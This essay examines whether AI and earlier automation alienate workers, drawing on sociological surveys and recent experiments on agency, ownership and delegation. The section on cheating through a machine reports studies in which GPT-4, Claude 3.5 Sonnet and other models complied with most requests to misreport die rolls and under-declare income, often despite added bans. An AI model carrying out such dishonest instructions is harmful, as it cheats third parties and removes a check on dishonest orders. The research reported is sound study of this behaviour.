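The other threat is loss of control, which can happen when people in an institution pursue its measures for their own sake. Suppose a company wants to hire people who will stay. Its data scientists need something they can count, so they train a model to predict who will still be there after five years. Managers may then value the prediction itself and forget what else makes a good employee. Vredenburgh compares this to American universities that built athletic facilities to rise in the rankings, when the money could often have done more for students elsewhere. A worker may adopt the measure and stop thinking about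 it, or feel torn between the measure and her own idea of the job.

*Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), a review of research on work and technology, reports a similar problem among specialists who try to raise websites in search results. They feel powerless and insecure because they must answer for algorithmic performance indicators they do not control.

Managers can also use software to steer people without giving orders. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) identifies six main mechanisms of algorithmic control, including restricting what workers can do and recommending what they should do. Vredenburgh gives the example of Uber, which did not show drivers the destination or fare before they accepted a ride and used misleading messages about demand to encourage them to work. A driver who is nudged this way may not notice it and, unlike an employee who gets an unexplained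 order from a manager, has nobody to ask about it.

Most of this evidence comes from platform work. Vredenburgh cites a World Bank estimate that about 6 per cent of the world's labour force works in the gig economy. Even these workers aren't completely isolated. Gray and Suri found workers sharing tips, guiding friends to trustworthy platforms and doing tasks together. A clerk in a benefits office has colleagues and a supervisor, so she is at less risk of isolation unless the office automates their work too.

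### Trust, markets and good results

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Seth Lazar (2022) imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by chance, does well. Lazar thinks this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. He says the same of a community that has no idea why its officials act as they do. People rely on experts they don't understand all the time, and the clerk could trust the engineers in the same way. Lazar's analogy is only a weak objection to this, because the horoscope is right by luck and a good expert isn't. Lazar himself lists trust among the possible exceptions to his demand for explanations.

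A better reply is that trust can replace some kinds of understanding but not others. A patient can leave the chemistry of a drug to her doctor and still judge whether a longer life is worth the side effects. The clerk can likewise leave the arithmetic to the engineers if she knows what the allowance is for and whom the pass mark excludes. Vredenburgh asks for roughly this much understanding, which the citizens in her example lack. Outside the example there is also no oracle, so if nobody understands a system, its users have no expert to trust and can only go by its record. That is a good practical reason to want explanations, but it concerns the risk of mistakes, so it doesn't support her claim that explanations have value even when nothing goes wrong.

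It is also doubtful that workers ever understood large organisations. Vredenburgh concedes that the division of labour spreads knowledge across a firm and that markets are opaque too. She cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people act on information they don't have. When the price of tin rises, a manufacturer will use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. Hayek considered this a great advantage. If people can live without understanding markets, they can perhaps do the same with software.

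Vredenburgh draws the opposite conclusion, that people need explanations all the more because they can't see how the economy works. The explanations she wants are also general. The manufacturer can know how prices work without knowing why this one rose, and he doesn't have to defend the rise to anybody, whereas the clerk has to defend the refusal. Still, the objection makes it harder to blame automation. Vredenburgh describes ways in which AI can hide a workplace from its workers, but she doesn't compare their understanding before and after it arrived, and whether earlier machines left workers more alienated would have to be measured.

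The hardest objection to answer is that the oracle's society may not be worse off. Its citizens have justice, and many real people would happily give up explanations to get it. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want from automated systems, particularly reasons, are often difficult or impossible to extract. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. She also points out that people may not have a right to explanations even if explanations are valuable, because the burden of providing them may be too great.

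Seth Lazar would deny that good outcomes are enough. He imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. The next day none of them can prove their appointment, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any authority. More generally, he argues that people do not have equal standing with those in power if they cannot tell whether they are being treated as equals. This argument is strong for real governments but has less force in Vredenburgh's example, where the oracle can assure the citizens that all is well.

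Vredenburgh's own comparison with the false friend doesn't settle the matter either. The false friend deceives you about something bad, whereas the citizens are right about their society. They are more like someone who has a true friend but doesn't know the reasons for the friendship, which seems a much smaller loss. Some of readers' unease may also come from their experience of real institutions, where "trust us, it's fair" is a reason for suspicion. The example makes it plausible that understanding has some value of its own, but doesn't show that the value is large. Vredenburgh doesn't claim that it outweighs everything else, and accepts that if a job serves a bad purpose, explaining it fully gives nobody a good reason to identify with it. She adds that workers who understand how an institution treats them may discover that others are in the same position, which can be a basis for acting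 together.

### What people learn at work

That last point makes understanding politically useful, and recent work on algorithmic management develops the idea. In *Trust the System* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Orlando Lazar, a philosopher at King's College London, asks whether being managed by software makes people worse at governing themselves. Long before computers, Adam Smith feared that repetitive work would stunt the abilities people need for political life. John Stuart Mill hoped that workers who practised self-government on a small scale would learn to exercise it on a larger one.

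Orlando Lazar's examples suggest what people might learn instead. An Amazon warehouse worker who was fired for working too slowly recalled a manager telling him, "We didn't fire you, the machine fired you". A man who collects goods in a British supermarket's distribution centre said that people at work kept repeating "just trust the system". Workers who hear this every day may get used to the idea that nobody makes the decisions about them and that there is no point in asking for reasons. If so, understanding one's workplace would matter even to somebody who rejects Vredenburgh's claim that it is valuable in itself.

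It is hard to say how many people this affects. Orlando Lazar cites an OECD study in which 90 per cent of American firms and 74 per cent of European firms used software to automate management at least partly, but he notes that for many this may mean little more than recording when employees arrive and leave. In the United States, 55 per cent of the firms surveyed used more intrusive tools that monitor the content and tone of employees' conversations. The evidence that habits learned at work carry over into politics is weaker. Studies of whether democratic workplaces produce more active citizens have had some tentatively positive findings but remain inconclusive, partly because few such workplaces exist.

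## Did earlier automation alienate workers?

Factories automated much of their work decades before benefits offices did, and sociologists asked the workers how it affected them. Clavey's *Measuring Detachment and Discontent* counts 66 articles on alienation in the *American Sociological Review* between 1950 and 1960, and more than 275 between 1960 and 1970. We can use this research to test whether people generally lose control and understanding of their work when machines take over parts of it, though it doesn't show how the benefits clerk feels about her software.

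### Turning alienation into questions

Marx thought wage labour alienated everyone who did it, so his theory gave survey researchers little to compare. In *On The Meaning of Alienation* (1959), the American sociologist Melvin Seeman separated five meanings of the word and defined each so that researchers could test it. Blauner (1964), a former factory worker, adapted four of these meanings to factory work in *Alienation and freedom*.

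| Form of alienation | Seeman's meaning | Blauner's version for the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Powerlessness | Expecting that one's actions will not bring about the results one wants | Other people or a machine control the worker, who cannot change this |
| Meaninglessness | Being unable to predict what will follow from one's actions | The worker makes a small part of something and cannot see how it fits the rest |
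| Normlessness | Expecting to reach one's goals only by means that society disapproves of | Not used |
| Isolation | Caring little about the goals one's society values | The worker does not feel part of a workplace community |
| Self-estrangement | Doing something only for a later reward | The job is just a way to earn a wage |

Seeman's definitions concern what people expect and value, so two people in the same job can get different alienation scores. A clerk who wrongly believed she could change the office's decisions would not be powerless in his sense. The definitions therefore capture subjective alienation much better than objective alienation.

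### Blauner's four industries

Blauner compared printers, textile workers, car workers and chemical operators. A printer was then a craftsman who largely set his own pace. A textile worker minded a row of machines, and a car worker on the assembly line repeated one small task at the speed of the line. A chemical operator watched instruments and adjusted a process that otherwise ran by itself. To study the workers' attitudes, Blauner reanalysed a 1947 survey of about 3,000 factory workers by the pollster Elmo Roper, and he added case studies of particular industries.

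Blauner found the least alienation among printers and the most on the car assembly line. Operators in continuous-process plants, such as chemical works and oil refineries, were much less alienated than the car workers. When he arranged the industries in the order their technologies had developed, alienation rose and then fell.

*På jagt efter den nye arbejderklasse* (Knudsen, 1989), a Danish article on this debate, sets out Blauner's argument that automation gave operators back a feeling of control because they could make their own decisions, learn on the job and experience production as one process. Blauner also argued that they worked in small groups that needed little supervision, and that owners could afford to pay well and offer secure jobs because wages were a small part of an automated plant's costs.

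The last part of this explanation weakens the rest. If chemical workers were content because their employers were rich, an equally automated plant with a poor owner might have had unhappy operators. Knudsen also objects that Blauner sorted workers by industry, which is only a rough guide to the machines they used. The curve is also only an inference about history, because Blauner compared different people in different industries and did not follow anyone from an assembly line into a control room.

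In *Alienation And Factory Workers*, a 1965 review of Blauner's book, Hausknecht is more worried about what Blauner measured. Textile workers did monotonous work but showed little self-estrangement. Blauner explained that they lived in traditional communities where nobody expected to control their work or express themselves through it, whereas printers expected both. A questionnaire may therefore record low alienation among people who have never had much control. Hausknecht thinks Blauner came close to treating alienation as the opposite of job satisfaction.

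Blauner also knew that workers could lack power over company policy, the conditions of their employment and the ownership of what they made. He set these aside because he thought manual workers cared mainly about control over their immediate tasks. That may have been true of them, but control over policy matters most in the benefits office, where a clerk could arrange her day as she liked and still have no say over the pass mark.

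### Testing the curve

Shepard, in *Man-Machine Relationships, Attitudes Toward Work and Meanings in the Work Role* (1968), tested the curve directly. He surveyed craftsmen and assembly-line workers in the car industry, and monitors of automated equipment in an oil refinery. He measured powerlessness as a lack of freedom and control at work, meaninglessness as not knowing how one's job related to other people's, and normlessness as how far promotion depended on something other than merit. All three were higher among the assembly-line workers than among the craftsmen or the monitors. The pattern remained when he controlled separately for age, education and income.

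Shepard's comparison between craftsmen and assemblers is quite convincing, since both groups worked in the car industry. His monitors worked at a refinery, so he could not separate the effect of their machines from the effect of their employer. Local union officials helped him with the car workers, while the refinery's management helped him with the monitors, so the two groups may have had different ideas about who would read their answers.

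Hull, Friedman and Rogers (1982), in *The Effect of Technology on Alienation from Work*, tested the curve on 110 industrial organisations and 245 retrained printers. The printers were a useful group because they had learned their craft before automation changed it. Vallas and Yarrow (1987), in *Advanced Technology and Worker Alienation*, criticise the study but accept that its findings seem to count against the Marxist prediction that advanced technology would take away workers' skills and alienate them further. They object that the study used job satisfaction to measure alienation and ignored relations between workers and managers. For example, a printer whose union has won him a job for life may be happier working at a keyboard than one who expects to be dismissed.

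Haddad and Senter (2017), in *The Relationship of Technology to Workers' Alienation*, analysed a 1972–73 survey of 1,455 employed Americans, chosen to represent both office and manual workers, and found some support for Blauner. The type of technology in a person's job had a statistically significant but moderate effect on alienation. Personal characteristics and the setting of the job mattered more.

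Other surveys suggest why technology predicts so little about alienation. Kohn (1976), in *Occupational structure and alienation*, studied a sample of American men in civilian jobs and found that owning the business or holding a high rank affected alienation only indirectly. Close supervision, routine and a lack of complexity in the work had a considerable direct effect on powerlessness, self-estrangement and normlessness. Mottaz (1981), in *Some determinants of work alienation*, surveyed 1,313 employees in seven occupational groups and linked self-estrangement to a lack of control over tasks and a lack of meaningful work, which explained it better than the employees' backgrounds did. A machine can increase or reduce both supervision and routine, which may be why the type of machine predicts alienation only weakly. However, Mottaz relied on employees' descriptions of both their jobs and their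 feelings, and unhappy people may describe their jobs more negatively.

### Similar refineries in two countries

For *In Search of the New Working Class* (1978), the English sociologist Duncan Gallie tested whether automation itself determined how workers felt. If it did, workers at similar plants would feel similarly. Knudsen reports that Gallie chose two British and two French oil refineries with similar technology, gave questionnaires to their manual workers, read company documents and interviewed key people.

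Gallie tested two opposite predictions. Blauner expected automation to bring workers and managers together. The French sociologist Serge Mallet had argued in 1963 that it would produce a "new working class", whose close ties to the firm would lead it to demand control over its technical and economic decisions. The British refineries partly fitted Blauner's prediction and the French ones partly fitted Mallet's. Gallie attributed the difference to managers and unions. British managers gave workers considerable influence, and British unions bargained locally and cooperatively. French managers were paternalistic and tried to divide the workforce, while French unions treated disputes as part of a national class struggle.

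This is strong evidence that workplaces using the same technology can have very different relations at work. But Knudsen points out that Gallie did not compare the refineries with less automated factories, so the findings don't rule out an effect of technology. Workers in all four refineries might still have been better off than workers on an assembly line.

Theo Nichols and Huw Beynon studied a department of a British fertiliser plant where the production process was fully automated. Half the workers there still carried sacks from conveyor belts to lorries, a quarter drove vehicles, and only a quarter watched control panels. The men at the panels found the work dull, lonely and often stressful. One spent four years in a room about three metres by five, where he might see nobody for hours when the plant ran well, and he began to lose his temper with his family. Another took readings every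 two hours and sometimes hoped that something would go wrong.

These men oversaw a whole process, as Blauner's operators did, but they rarely had anything to decide. Pierre Naville, another French sociologist, had expected automation to cause this kind of boredom. Knudsen thinks Naville was more pessimistic than Mallet partly because he looked only at control rooms, while Mallet also considered maintenance workers, technicians and engineers. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether an automated plant alienates its workers because they studied different groups of them.

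### Braverman and the loss of skill

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Braverman rejected the idea that automation would reverse the damage done by the assembly line. Braverman, a Marxist who had been an apprentice in a Brooklyn naval shipyard, argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution to pay less for labour and control it more closely. For example, machinists once worked out for themselves how to cut a piece of metal. With a numerically controlled machine, a programmer in an office works out the cuts, and the machinist mostly loads the metal and watches. The knowledge of how to make the cuts has moved from the machinist to the programmer, even if the factory as a whole is more skilled than before.

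The history of printing supports him. In *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft*, Wallace and Kalleberg (1982) traced a decline in printers' skills between 1931 and 1978. As profits fell after the Second World War, many large printing firms brought in new equipment, especially computerised typesetting. Printers, the least alienated workers in Blauner's study, lost much of the craft that had protected them from alienation. Blauner's curve suggests that automation benefits workers who come from an assembly line but offers little to those who come from a craft.

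Knight (1980), in *Back to Work*, welcomed Braverman's return to the question of how work is organised but thought he sometimes tailored the facts to his theory. On automation, Braverman relied mainly on one researcher, James Bright of Harvard Business School, although many others had studied it. He also said little about how workers experienced their jobs, so his evidence concerns objective alienation. Blauner's evidence mostly concerns subjective alienation, which means both men could be right about the same plant.

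Vallas studied the American communications industry, which was already highly automated, in *New Technology, Job Content, and Worker Alienation* (1988). Official statistics and survey data suggested that jobs became more skilled between 1950 and 1980, but a trend towards less skilled work followed as the industry became more competitive. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that automation always degrades work, or the view that it eventually improves work.

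### From touching pulp to reading screens

Shoshana Zuboff saw workers go through the change that Blauner had inferred from comparisons. She spent five years researching her 1988 book, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers* lists three paper mills, a pharmaceutical company, a bank, an insurance company and a telecommunications company among her sites.

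Workers at the mills used to judge the pulp partly by touch and smell. After computers took over the controls, the workers sat in front of screens and had to infer the state of the pulp from patterns in the data. In *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones explains that this required what Zuboff called "intellective skills", which include abstract thinking and explicit inference. Workers were apprehensive because they did not know what the numbers meant. Their apprehension could fade as they learned to read the data, or it could get worse.

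Zuboff distinguished two things a computer can do in such a workplace. It can automate a person's task, doing it with more continuity and control, as older machines did. It also records what it does, which produces information about the work that nobody had before. She called this "informating", and her website describes it as making visible activities that had been partly or completely opaque. At a mill she called Tiger Creek, production workers could at first see the same cost and price figures as their managers, and they used them to make very profitable changes.

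Managers often had reasons to keep workers from understanding the data. A worker who understands it may know more about the process than her manager, and Burton-Jones describes how managers who feel threatened may use the computer to automate while keeping the information from workers. Because they cannot shut workers out completely, they may also use the data to monitor them. Workers then use the system to protect themselves, and managers who rely on it for power can lose touch with what is happening.

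Zuboff's fieldwork shows that these things can happen, but not how often they do. Later researchers have done little to find out. Burton-Jones examined 186 articles in leading information-systems journals that cited her book, and only 33 discussed its ideas in any detail.

### Is the clerk a refinery operator or an assembly-line worker?

The clerk who confirms refusals at a screen watches over a process that a machine carries out, as Blauner's chemical operator does, but her job is in some ways closer to the assembly line. The operator can see the temperature change when he adjusts a valve, and he is responsible for a large part of the process. The clerk sees only a score, has no time to read most of the files, and may never find out whether a refusal was right. She has far too much to do and the men in the fertiliser plant had far too little, but like them she can't do much to steer the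 process.

The office could keep the same scoring software but show her how often tribunals overturn refusals at each score, give her time to investigate the cases that look wrong, and let her challenge the pass mark. She would then have information like the workers' at Tiger Creek, and some power to act on it. Similarly, a programmer who directs several AI agents may gain control over a whole project, or may spend the day approving code she has no time to read. Earlier automation alienated people less when they could see and control more of the process, and it is reasonable to expect the same of AI. The comparison with a refinery is limited, though, because engineers can usually explain a rise in its temperature but cannot always explain a statistical model's score.

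Surveys of AI at work can repeat the old problems of measurement. Jacobin's essay *An Agenda for De-Alienating Work* (2026) proposes starting again from intrinsic motivation, the value people find in an activity itself. This is close to the opposite of Seeman's self-estrangement, and researchers could measure it in an office that uses AI. But this measure would not show whether a clerk understood the refusals she issued. To find out, researchers would have to ask her to explain some of them and check her answers against the files.

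## Do people treat what a machine does for them as their own act?

People who regard what a machine does for them as their own act should feel that they caused it, and should be as unwilling to cheat through the machine as in person. Psychologists and economists have tested this in experiments on single acts and short tasks. The surveys of printers and refinery workers could not test it, because their questions were about whole jobs.

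### How long a button press seems to take

Psychologists can measure someone's sense of agency directly by asking how much control she felt. But Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, warn that people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt the same in all of them. Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When a person presses a key and a tone follows, she tends to judge the press as later than it was and the tone as earlier, so the interval between them seems shorter. The effect disappears if her finger moves involuntarily.

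In the original procedure, participants watch a clock hand that goes round about once every two and a half seconds. In some trials they press a key whenever they like and report where the hand was when they pressed it. In others they only hear a tone and report when it sounded. These trials show how accurately each person judges the two events separately. Then the key press causes a tone a quarter of a second later, and the researchers measure how far the reported times move towards each other. In a simpler version, participants estimate the interval between the key press and the tone.

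*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used the simpler version to study automation. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none particularly skilled at controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. When another aircraft appeared on the route, the plane needed a new heading. This took three steps: choosing the heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to put it into effect. A message reporting whether the plane had avoided the other aircraft appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the press, and participants estimated the delay.

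The experiment had four levels of automation. At the lowest level, participants performed all three steps. At the second, the computer chose the heading, and participants set it and pressed the button. At the third, the computer chose and set the heading, and participants only pressed the button. At the highest, they just watched. Everyone did nine trials at each level and then rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3.

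With each increase in automation, participants judged the delay to be longer and gave themselves less credit for the manoeuvre. They pressed the same button at three of the levels, but the delay that followed seemed longer when the computer had already chosen the heading. Their sense of agency apparently depended on what they had done before the press as well as the press itself. The benefits clerk who confirms a refusal after the software has scored the file is in much the same position as participants who only pressed the button.

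The evidence has some weak points. Automation did not significantly change the estimates when the delay was 0.75 seconds. At the highest level of automation, participants pressed no button, so they estimated the delay between a green light and a sound instead, which is a different judgement. Each person gave only three estimates for each combination of delay and automation, but Wen and colleagues describe intentional binding as a very noisy measure that needs many trials. They also report that studies disagree on whether it matches what people say about their control. The measure may partly reflect how people perceive cause and effect in general.

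Researchers could learn little about a career from even a perfect measure of this kind. The clerk's refusal takes effect over weeks, as the man's money runs out, and she may never hear about it. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Owning what one did not make*, point out that intentional binding concerns single actions and their effects, so researchers cannot assume that it measures authorship of something as extended as a text. Berberian's participants also had no earlier version of the job to miss and no time to get used to the new one. The apprehensive workers in Zuboff's paper mills had years to learn to read their screens, but an experiment of 36 trials can't show whether a lost sense of agency comes back.

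A sense of agency can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people felt they controlled another person's movements because they had heard instructions for those movements just beforehand. People feel strongly in control when they achieve what they intended, even if the details differ from what they expected. A clerk who aims to clear ninety files by five o'clock might therefore feel fully in control of her day while having almost no influence over who gets an allowance.

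### Whose work is it?

Psychological ownership lasts longer than the feeling of having pressed a button, and it can apply to a whole piece of work. Drawing on earlier research, Hong and colleagues say it develops in three ways: controlling a thing, knowing it intimately and investing oneself in it. Someone who works with AI may keep one of these and lose another.

In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026), people described two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own and one that did not. They tended to feel ownership when they had led the process or rewritten what the AI produced, and to lose it when they had only approved the output. One respondent wrote, "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Another did not understand much of the code AI had written, felt no responsibility for it and expected to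 be annoyed at having to repair it.

However, people could feel that work was theirs even if they could not have done it themselves. Only 42 per cent said they could definitely have done the task they felt was theirs without AI, against 63 per cent for the task they felt was not. Two respondents had longed to make children's books and graphic novels but could not draw, and one had given up writing children's books as a result. They felt the illustrated work was their own because AI had carried out an idea they already had. Some people gained a sense of ownership from bad output, because rejecting it helped them work out what they wanted.

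These percentages come from a small and unusual sample of 52 complete responses, mostly from highly educated people who used AI heavily. Wei and colleagues recruited them through professional networks, university mailing lists and social media. The gap between 42 and 63 per cent is about a dozen people. Respondents also chose which tasks to describe, and the ones they disowned were often routine emails or formatting they would rather not have done. People who feel no ownership of a formatted table have lost little, and they might have felt the same if they had formatted it by hand.

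Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) avoided the last problem in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* by giving everyone the same task and randomly assigning the help they got. Their 800 participants, recruited online, prepared to negotiate for a fictitious aid organisation that wanted to deliver food to a refugee camp. A local militia member controlled access. Participants had 15 minutes to study 15 documents, about 7,000 words, and then answered questions about each side's aims, what neither side would concede and what deal might work.

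One group had no AI, and a second had a chatbot that could answer questions about the documents. A third had the chatbot and a finished analysis that AI had written before they started. The fourth started with an empty version of that analysis, which the AI filled in during their conversation, and they could accept or reject its later changes. In the table below, coverage is the share of points on the negotiators' scoring list that participants' answers included. Both ratings run from 1 to 7.

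| Help available | Coverage | Feeling of control over the preparation | Ownership of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 26.5% | 5.04 | 5.91 |
| Chatbot | 28.8% | 5.11 | 5.52 |
| Finished analysis and chatbot | 29.8% | 5.12 | 5.23 |
| Analysis built up in conversation | 33.0% | 5.11 | 5.10 |

People with access to AI prepared slightly better and felt equally in control, but they were less inclined to call the result their own. Ownership ratings were lowest in the group that could steer the analysis as it developed, though not detectably different from those in the group with the finished analysis. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people keep their sense of ownership as long as they direct the process. One possible explanation is that Wei's would-be illustrators started with their own story, while Ma's participants started with somebody else's case and let AI write much of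 the analysis.

All four averages for ownership are well above the middle of the scale, so most of these people had not disowned their work. The effect on people who used the AI could be somewhat larger than the measured effect, because about 18 per cent of the chatbot group never sent it a message. However, fewer than half of those who entered the study finished it and met the conditions for inclusion, completion rates differed between the groups, and the participants were not professional negotiators. Ma and colleagues link the loss of ownership to research on alienation from work, but they accept that a 15-minute task cannot establish any long-term effect.

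The study's measure of control records whether people felt they could choose what to use, revise or ignore, but not how carefully they chose. A person can truthfully say she was free to reject the AI's analysis even if she never looked for a reason to. Only 2.4 per cent of the 2,992 messages participants sent asked the AI to check, defend, correct or support a claim.

How an AI system offers its help may matter as much as how good the help is. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed 50 people videos of a team meeting in which an AI assistant advised the team's leader. Half of them answered as if they were the leader. They rated the leader's sense of accountability at 5.72 out of 7 when the assistant was competent and spoke only if asked, but at 4.53 when it was competent and kept volunteering suggestions. When the assistant was incompetent, speaking up made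 almost no difference to the rating. The participants were only imagining the job, but the result suggests that the benefits office could try hiding the software's score until the clerk has read the file and formed her own view.

People can feel little ownership of work and still declare themselves its authors, as they did with AI-written text in research cited by Hong and colleagues. Ratings of ownership also don't measure whether people behave any worse when they feel that work is not really theirs.

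### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied behaviour directly in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. Many of the experiments used a standard test of honesty, in which participants saw a die roll, reported the number and earned one cent for each point they reported. Nothing stopped them from lying. The ten rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while someone who reported a 6 every time earned 60.

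In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it. Köbis and colleagues varied how participants gave the instructions. The lowest figure in this table covers the first two studies together and comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release on the research.

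| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Specified what the program should report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a completely dishonest set of examples | About half |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

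Someone who turns a dial towards profit can easily guess what the program will do, but she hasn't spelled out the lie, as she would by writing a rule that turns every 2 into a 6. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to seem dishonest to themselves or others, and that a vague instruction makes it easier to cheat without seeming so. This explanation fits the order of the results, but they had not expected honesty to fall so far with explicit rules, which leave nothing vague.

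Cheating may also have been easier for participants who delegated because they could approve it as a general policy instead of doing it case by case. A participant who reported in person had to look at each roll and type a false number, up to ten times. One who delegated gave instructions for all ten rolls at once, by choosing a set of examples, choosing a dial setting, or writing a rule for each of the six numbers on the die. An office that sets a pass mark also makes a general choice, without having to look at individual people such as the man with the damaged spine.

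The dial figure is less dramatic than it looks, because Köbis and colleagues counted people as honest only if they turned the dial all the way to accuracy. Someone who stopped one notch short counted as a partial cheat, though they may have seen that setting as a sensible compromise. The main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers that people or programs reported instead of sorting people into categories, and the dial result held when they relabelled its two ends.

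The second study had 801 participants, and those offered a machine could either use it or report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and they were roughly as dishonest as the people required to delegate in the first study. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate if they could instruct the machine with examples or a dial. That did not happen, so there is little sign that people sought a machine that would give them an excuse.

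None of this proves that people regard the machine's lies as somebody else's. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers. Some participants may have felt less responsible for what the program reported. Others may have known that the lie was theirs and preferred a method that would let them deny it, which would mean they were not alienated from the act.

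### Agents who can refuse

In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI model to report die rolls for them. The participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some dishonesty, which was close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. The study found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the machine than from the human.

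Köbis and colleagues then repeated the study with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, with 35 per cent of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. This time they wanted machines to under-report slightly more than human agents. On average, they intended human agents to declare 85.0 per cent of the income and machines to declare 82.9 per cent. Outside raters who read the instructions could not detect a difference.

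Human and machine agents differed far more in their behaviour than in the instructions they received. Humans and GPT-4 both followed more than 96 per cent of the honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible in the die game, human agents complied 42 per cent of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, and GPT-4 complied 93 per cent. In the tax game the rates were 26 and 61 per cent. In both games, the same number of these dishonest requests would therefore produce more than twice as much complete cheating if they went to GPT-4 instead of a human. The human agents who refused gave up a bonus.

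People might have worded their requests to machines differently, so Köbis and colleagues also gave the machines the instructions written for humans, and the humans those written for machines. The machines still complied, and many of the humans still refused.

In a separate test on the die game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent. The researchers tried adding a general reminder about fairness, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or an outright ban on misreporting, either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever they used. The other three models mostly went on cheating unless the ban came at the end of the request. A company would find that hard to do, because it would need a separate ban for every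 kind of dishonesty it could think of.

All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages may not match the compliance rates of current models. Developers can train a model to refuse more often, but newer models do not necessarily refuse more, since the oldest of these four was the easiest to deter.

Weber wanted an official who disagreed with an order to object and then carry it out. Many of the human agents in these experiments instead disobeyed their instructions and reported honestly. An organisation that replaces such people with software loses a check on dishonest orders that it may not have known it had. The experiments probably overstate the strength of this check in an ordinary office, because a clerk who disobeys may lose her job, while an online participant loses only a small bonus.

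### Machines and other intermediaries

People delegated selfish decisions to other people long before they could delegate them to machines. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), the economists John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber had participants either decide for themselves how much money to share with a stranger or hire another participant to decide for them. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people tended to choose the agents who would give away the least, and donations fell. They could get this result without asking any agent to be selfish, by continuing to hire those who shared little.

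Köbis and colleagues found something similar when they let people pick an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls. People preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but they were more likely to choose a completely dishonest agent if it was a machine.

It is harder to tell whether the dial's effect depends on the agent being a machine. Köbis and colleagues compared human and machine agents only when participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, and found little or no difference in what people asked for. They gave the dial only to people instructing a machine. But managers often set vague goals for human staff too. A director who tells her department to cut spending by a tenth, without asking how, is doing much the same as someone who turns the dial towards profit. The very low honesty in the dial condition may therefore come from the vagueness of the instruction,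 which any intermediary allows. To find out, an experiment would have to give people a dial for instructing a human agent.

People sometimes behave differently simply because they are dealing with a machine. *Delegation to artificial agents* cites research by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they interacted with a machine instead of another human. The machine in that research was the other party and did not act on people's behalf. The paper's own experiment found that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Each player has a selfish reason to want the group to succeed, so a delegate is less useful as cover for selfishness than it was in the sharing game.

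A separate question is whether other people treat a machine's choice as the choice of the person it acts for. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, ran an online experiment with 3,552 people, most of whom played two-player games about sharing, trust and cooperation. In some pairs, ChatGPT made one player's decisions, but that player still received the money. When players could choose whether to delegate, they gave ChatGPT 38 per cent of their decisions if the other player would know and 41 per cent if not.

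The other players were less trusting and less cooperative when ChatGPT was deciding. They trusted a human decision-maker 74 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 62 per cent of the time, although a real person stood to gain or lose in both cases. They also gave less money back when ChatGPT had chosen to trust them, as if they were less grateful to a person when the software had made the choice. They don't seem to have been punishing the choice to delegate, since they were no less generous when the person had chosen to delegate than when ChatGPT had been assigned at random. When they could not tell whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as they did towards a human.

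Dvorak and colleagues measured mainly how the other players reacted, so their results provide little evidence about whether the people who delegated regarded ChatGPT's choices as their own. Players also could not delegate their decisions to another human, so some of the distrust might have arisen with any delegate, human or machine.

People may also prefer not to delegate at all. In Köbis and colleagues' die game, 74 per cent of those who gave instructions said, after trying the task both ways, that they would prefer to do it themselves in future. The figure was the same in the tax game. The preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated shared it. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people should do such tasks themselves by default. Staff may no longer have that choice in an office that has already automated the work.

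## Does a human approval show that someone understood the decision?

When an organisation automates most of a task, it often still requires a person to approve the result before it takes effect. The benefits clerk does this when she presses the button to confirm a refusal. Afterwards, anyone who checks the records can see that someone with the authority to refuse the man's claim did so. Whether she also understood the refusal depends on how much time she had and how she used it.

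### When decisions arrive faster than people can read them

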